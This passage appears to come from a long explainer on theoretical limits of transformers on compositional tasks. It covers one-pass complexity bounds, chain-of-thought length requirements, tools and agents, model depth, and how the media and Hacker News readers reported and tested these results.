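Quanta Magazine had published a more careful account of closely related theory ten months earlier, in March 2024. *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* states the main condition for the limits, which is that the user expects an immediate answer. William Merrill, whose work with Ashish Sabharwal placed one-pass transformers in TC⁰, calls transformers "quite weak" in that case. Daniel Hsu of Columbia University adds that such proofs rule out only perfect performance in all cases, and that a transformer might handle special cases well.

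The March 2024 article also gives the history behind this condition. In 2019 Pablo Barceló and two colleagues proved that an idealised transformer that repeatedly reads its own output can do anything a Turing machine can, which means any computation. Their assumptions were unrealistic, and Merrill and Sabharwal then studied a more realistic transformer whose first output had to be its final answer. Readers learn early that the weakness applies to one way of using the model. The January 2025 article mentions chain of thought only after the limits, as one of several ways to get past them.

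In a seminar talk in November 2024, Steifer also gave an example of a model answering directly. Steifer gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash four facts about who advised whom and asked for the advisor of the advisor of the advisor of Alice. Alice's advisor was Charlie, Charlie's was Bob and Bob's was Dave, so the correct answer was Dave. Gemini answered Bob, one step short. Steifer had asked for only the name, so the model could not write out the steps. The example illustrates the task, but four facts are too few to test the proofs.

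### Hacker News and the zebra puzzle

Programmers discussed the January 2025 article on the forum Hacker News, in a thread titled *Recent results show that LLMs struggle with compositional tasks*. One reader said the claim that some problems will "always be beyond" language models was probably false, because the result seemed to cover only a single forward pass and not models such as o1 and o3, which write thousands of tokens before answering. Ananthaswamy had left out this single-pass condition. Another reader replied that the claim was hardly controversial, since AI companies had turned to tools and longer reasoning to get past the limits of predicting the next token. A third considered the formal proof a real achievement but found Quanta's conclusions and headline overdramatic.

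OpenAI had just released o3-mini, and several readers tried it on the zebra puzzle. One suspected that the original was in the training data and changed most of the words. The houses became huts, the Englishman a Scotsman, the dog a parrot and the coffee kombucha. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini answered that the Brazilian drank water and the German owned the zebra. This was correct, because they had replaced the Norwegian and the Japanese man in the original puzzle. The full version of DeepSeek's R1 also solved the puzzle, but a smaller model derived from it did not.

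Other readers doubted that this ruled out memorisation. One pointed out that language models can translate, so new names may not make a puzzle new to them. Another reader changed some words and gave the puzzle to o1, which recognised it, treated an unfamiliar cigarette brand as a likely mistake and fell back on "the classic conclusion". The reader who had tested o3-mini admitted that the cigarette brands should have been changed too. The question about the zebra had also stayed the same.

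Another reader posted the explanation that o3-mini gave for the original puzzle after 66 seconds. One step is circular. The green house stands immediately to the right of the ivory one, and at that point the pair could be either the third and fourth houses or the fourth and fifth. The model rejected the first option because the third house would turn out to be red, but then used this rejection to show that the third house was red. Ruling out the first option properly takes a long chain of deductions about drinks, pets and cigarettes. The final answer can still be right, just as Dziri and colleagues found correct products with faulty steps, but an explanation like this is weak evidence that the model worked the answer out.

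The readers' tests were single attempts at one famous puzzle, and in most of them the model only had to say who drinks water and who owns the zebra. Dziri and colleagues used many puzzles and required the complete grid of houses and attributes. The readers' tests still show that GPT-4's score of 0% was not a permanent limit for transformers, because a model can hardly retrieve the answer to a thoroughly reworded puzzle without at least matching each new name to its old role.

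One reader in the Hacker News thread instead had o3-mini translate the clues into a program in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The translation took about 20 seconds, and the program found the right answer. Others asked whether the model had solved the puzzle or only translated it. One responded by asking whether it would matter if the model ran the program itself.

### "Programmers admit"

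About three weeks after the Quanta article, the website Mind Matters published a much less careful version, headlined *Programmers admit fundamental limits to chatbot thinking*. The site is associated with the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which promotes the idea that human beings are exceptional. Mind Matters turned Ananthaswamy's headline, about chatbot software beginning to "face" limitations, into a claim that chatbot developers were beginning to "face up to" the limitations of their products.

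Dziri, Peng, Wilson and Ye worked at universities or a research institute and were presenting or discussing research findings, not conceding faults in products they had built, so the words "programmers" and "admit" do not fit them. Mind Matters quotes two paragraphs from the end of Ananthaswamy's article, including the claim about pattern matching. It leaves out the article's mentions of the single layer and the conjecture, and its remark that this is not the end of language models.

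The piece then contrasts these "hands-on programmers" with "celebs" such as Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had predicted human-level AI within a few years, and tells readers to believe one side or the other. The proofs do not require that choice, since they concern particular tasks under particular conditions and include no timeline for human-level AI. Mind Matters bases its argument that language models will not reach human-level AI on the economist Gary Smith's view that the models do not understand how text relates to the real world. That argument does not depend on function composition, and the theorems neither support nor refute it.

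## Do chain of thought, tools and larger models escape the limits?

The proofs about composition and about fixed numbers of layers apply to a transformer that must answer in a single forward pass. Chatbots can now write out intermediate steps and run programs, and developers can build larger models. Each one changes a condition the proofs rely on.

### A written step supplies the missing key

Peng and colleagues accept that chain of thought can solve a single composition. In their example, the prompt contains the facts that Alan Turing was born in London and that London is in the UK, followed by a question about Turing's country of birth. The model first writes "London" and then, on the next pass, only has to look up London's country, a step that a second layer would otherwise do.

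Their Theorem 2 concerns longer cascades, in which a model starts from a given item and applies a table with n entries K times in a row. They prove that the number of steps a single layer must write out grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)).

The proof uses a problem called pointer chasing. Alice and Bob each hold a table whose entries point into the other's table, and they want to know where a path of a given length ends. If they take turns in the right order, each message only has to name the next entry, which takes about log n bits. With one round too few, they cannot follow the path one entry at a time and have to send large parts of their tables. Earlier work showed that for a path with about c moves in each table, they then need at least n/(2000c) − 2c log n bits, even if they are allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

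To apply this to a transformer, Peng and colleagues join the two tables into one, so that each lookup in Alice's half leads to Bob's half and back again. Alice and Bob then run the layer together. For every written step, each sends the other the partial sums for their own half, just as Faye did for Xavier, and both work out the next token. A chain of R steps therefore takes 2R rounds and 2RH(d + 1)p bits. If the layer could finish K lookups in fewer than about K steps, the conversation would be too short to follow the path and would use at most about 2KHdp bits. The proof sets

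K = (1/100) √(n/(Hdp)),

which makes 2KHdp equal to n/(5000K). That is less than half of the n/(2000K) bits that Alice and Bob would need, and the remaining term is small by comparison, so no such layer exists.

Theorem 2 requires roughly one written step for each lookup in the proof's cascade, and a chain of thought that writes down each result in turn meets that requirement. Peng and colleagues write that chain of thought needs an "arbitrarily large number" of steps, but the number grows only because the cascade gets longer.

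The theorem also takes effect only when n is very large. For a layer with GPT-3's dimensions, Hdp is 196,608, so n must be about 7.9 billion for the cascade in the proof to reach two lookups, and about 197 billion for it to reach ten.

### How long must a chain be?

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, studied a simplified single-layer transformer with hard attention, in which each head takes everything from the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over many. Once the table is large enough, this transformer needs exactly ℓ chain-of-thought steps for ℓ compositions, regardless of its precision or number of heads.

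The argument is simplest for one head, which can fetch one entry per step. Suppose every entry it fetches points to an item that has not come up before. The path then never loops, so ℓ − 1 fetched entries can extend it by at most ℓ − 1 places, and the final answer is still undetermined. More heads can fetch more entries at once, but Barceló and colleagues prove that this does not reduce the number of steps needed when the table is large.

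In the task that Chen and colleagues studied, a single layer with ordinary attention also needs only L written steps for a chain of L lookups.

With chain of thought, a transformer can do much more than follow pointers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in P if the number of steps it writes may grow as a power of the input's length. The four main tasks that Theorem 3 rules out all belong to P, so a model that writes enough steps can in principle do them, even if the conjectures behind the theorem are true.

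The drawback is that the chain may have to be long. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that for several problems its length must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. These problems are parity (whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s), multiplication, finding the median, and determining whether a path connects two points in a network.

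Their proof shows that if a chain of thought is much shorter than the input, one can set part of the input so that the rest no longer affects the answer. This is possible for a question such as "are all the bits 1?", because a single 0 makes the answer no, but not for parity, because flipping any remaining bit changes the answer. A chain that short therefore cannot compute parity. The proof assumes hard attention, which cannot count by averaging, so it does not contradict the result that one forward pass can in principle multiply.

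Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits. Chains of thought worked if they gave the running parity at every position, or at every second or third, but sparser ones failed. The researchers note that reasoning models have sometimes written millions of tokens for a single task.

### What training finds

Training may not find the settings that these constructions use, and a trained model may not follow the steps reliably.

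In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues asked which step-by-step methods a model can learn from short examples and apply to longer ones. Under an idealised account of learning and with a fixed vocabulary, they found that the methods certain to carry over solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that already contains every problem a single forward pass can solve. Much of the extra power that Merrill and Sabharwal proved may therefore be hard to learn.

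One obstacle is that a long calculation changes stored values many times, so the model must pick the latest value out of a text full of old ones. Kraus and colleagues give each storage location its own label and record every change as a pair, the old value and the new one. A transformer can then find the current value by counting, because it is the one that the location has switched to more often than away from. They prove that, with an unlimited supply of labels, a model can learn to carry out any computation in this format. Labels and records of changes also helped their trained models with longer problems.

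The choice of training examples matters too. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for a correct final answer regardless of the steps it wrote. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analysed this in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, using a simplified one-layer transformer that must follow a chain of links to its end. If enough of the examples start near the end, the model learns to move one link at a time, and this method also works on longer chains. Without such easy examples, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged even after exponentially long training.

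A model that has learned the right method can still slip. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that small errors in attention build up over a long task until one of them produces a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, the number of directions in which an error can go. For q = 2 it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

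where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, for example, accuracy is about 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In one task, a long composition, each step multiplies the previous result by one given number and adds another. The formula fitted this task and most of the others well, but failed completely on one. A formula with a constant chance of error per token, similar to what Dziri and colleagues assumed in their mathematical argument, fitted poorly.

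Because all three models reason step by step, Raju and Netrapalli offer their account as an alternative to the view that transformers cannot express compositions. Other kinds of accumulating error could produce a similar curve, so a good fit does not prove that noisy attention is the cause. But one would expect a gradual decline from a model that has learned a method and carries it out imperfectly.

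### Experiments with and without a chain

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with chain of thought in three openly available models. Direct answers on the first four benchmarks in the table were limited to 32 or 64 tokens, and chains of thought to 2,048. The study used 800 questions from each of those four benchmarks and 164 from HumanEval.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, direct → chain | Llama-3.1-8B, direct → chain | Qwen2.5-32B, direct → chain |
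|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

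Chains of thought raised the mathematics scores by 54 to 68 points and made little difference to questions that mostly test knowledge. The benefit grew with the number of steps in a problem. On GSM8K, the largest model's direct accuracy fell from 54.2% on one-step problems to 18.0% on problems with four to six steps, while its accuracy with a chain fell only from 97.9% to 91.5%. Changing the names and numbers in the problems left the gap between direct answers and chains at 60 to 65 points, so the models were not simply recalling answers. Kurtulush has no explanation for the large drop in the smallest model's programming score.

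The results fit the general idea that a model can do only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass. But they do not test Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem, because Kurtulush calculates that it applies to the 7B model only at about 10^(10^34.4) tokens or more.

A longer answer also gives a model more computation, whatever the text contains. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, separated the effect of the extra computation from that of the text by letting models finish their chains of thought and then replacing the text with filler before the final answer. In their main task, an object with 60 possible orientations goes through a series of rotations, and the model must name the final orientation. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that contains it. If so, no model can do noticeably better than guessing in a single pass when the series is long enough.

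He and colleagues trained small transformers to write down the orientation after every rotation, and these models were right every time for up to 128 rotations. With filler, random tokens or a fixed template in place of the chain of thought, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Their accuracy therefore depended on the content of the chain, since extra tokens alone did not help.

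He and colleagues then gave the task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each rotation, the prompt listed the result for all 60 orientations, so the task was to apply a series of lookup tables, as in Theorem 2. With its full chain of thought, the largest model scored 62% on four rotations and 29% on eight. With filler or no chain, every model scored 3% or less. On longer series, no model scored above 7.5% even with its chain. Tables of 60 entries are far too small for Theorem 2 to apply, and small transformers trained on the task managed 128 rotations, so the Qwen3 failures reflect what those models had learned.

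Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four reasoning models by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and that of Qwen3-32B by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. These losses are harder to interpret, because a finished chain usually contains the answer, which the filler also removes. Shuffling the chain's sentences, which keeps the answer readable, changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The tests show that the models could not recover most answers in one pass, but not that every written step was necessary.

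### Tools and agents

A model that runs a program doesn't have to compute the answer itself. In the Prolog test on Hacker News, for example, o3-mini only had to translate the zebra puzzle's clues into Prolog. In the communication puzzle, a tool would let Xavier look up the right entry in Faye's table, so her message wouldn't have to describe the whole table. The theorems still hold for the transformer, but they don't limit the combined system in the same way. The model still has to choose the right tool, give it the correct facts and read the result.

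Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, compared chain of thought with access to an exact solver on puzzles in which a model must rearrange up to 16 items by swapping neighbours. They tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% with chain of thought and 76% to 94% with the solver. The remaining failures with the solver came from formatting and copying errors between it and the model.

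The authors point out that the solver was perfect for these puzzles, so the gap is the most that delegation could gain. They also disclose that one of them works for companies with a possible commercial interest in AI systems that use tools.

The three see the failures without tools as a sign of a limit in the architecture. Extra training on 5,000 optimal solutions raised the accuracy of one small model by only 0.9 points. But they estimate that an attention layer like GPT-3's can distinguish about 2^18,425 states, while 16 items have only about 2^44 arrangements. They conclude that total capacity is not the constraint and propose that attention becomes less precise as the chain grows. A chain could also solve the puzzles by a simple method, repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Poor scores on the puzzles are therefore evidence of unreliable execution, and no theorem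 about composition explains them.

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that agents, which combine repeated calls to a model with tools and external memory, can overcome a limit that remains with chain of thought. A single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with chain of thought. Rounding makes the numbers that mark positions repeat and turns very small attention weights into zero, so on extremely long inputs the model cannot distinguish sums that differ only in how often one piece repeats. Merrill and Sabharwal's result avoids this limit because it lets precision grow with the length of the text.

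Qiao and colleagues construct an agent in which one transformer determines whether to continue, another carries out the next small step, and simple tools write the result to memory. Because the memory can grow without limit and each call handles only a small piece of it, the agent can compute anything a Turing machine can.

They also tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. The agents' tools only fetched the operation the model had chosen and replaced it with the model's result, so the model did all the arithmetic. At 30 operations, the agents were more accurate than the same models working alone by 23 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, the agents sometimes did no better or slightly worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake. For GLM-4.5-Air, mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126,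 while answers cut off or badly formatted rose from 11 to 90.

### Larger models

A larger model can solve harder problems, but as Peng told Quanta Magazine, the problems can grow too. By Theorem 1, a layer with ten times the capacity of GPT-3's reaches its limit at tables of about 117,600 entries instead of 14,350. But every machine with fixed memory and time has such limits, and Peng's reply doesn't settle whether anyone needs to solve problems large enough to make a given model fail.

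The number of layers also matters more than a model's overall size. Widening a single layer does not remove the limit in Theorem 1, but adding a second layer does. Theorem 3 applies to transformers with any fixed number of layers. Its derivability task is to tell whether a path connects two points in a network. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a transformer can do this if it has enough blank positions to work in and its number of layers grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.

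The method joins known paths end to end, so each round doubles the length of the paths it can detect, and twenty rounds cover paths of about a million steps. Such models probably cannot solve circuit evaluation or Horn-SAT, because most theorists believe that those tasks cannot be divided into parallel work in this way. A model with a long enough chain of thought can solve them.

He and colleagues measured how many rotations trained transformers of different depths could follow without a chain of thought. Models with two layers could follow about 8, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Doubling the number of layers thus let the models follow nearly four times as many rotations, but each still failed beyond some length, as Peng predicted in the reply.

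On the mathematics problems in Kurtulush's experiment, writing out steps improved accuracy much more than using a larger model did. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 23.1% of GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 91.1% when it wrote out its steps, while the 32-billion-parameter model solved 39.9% when it answered directly.
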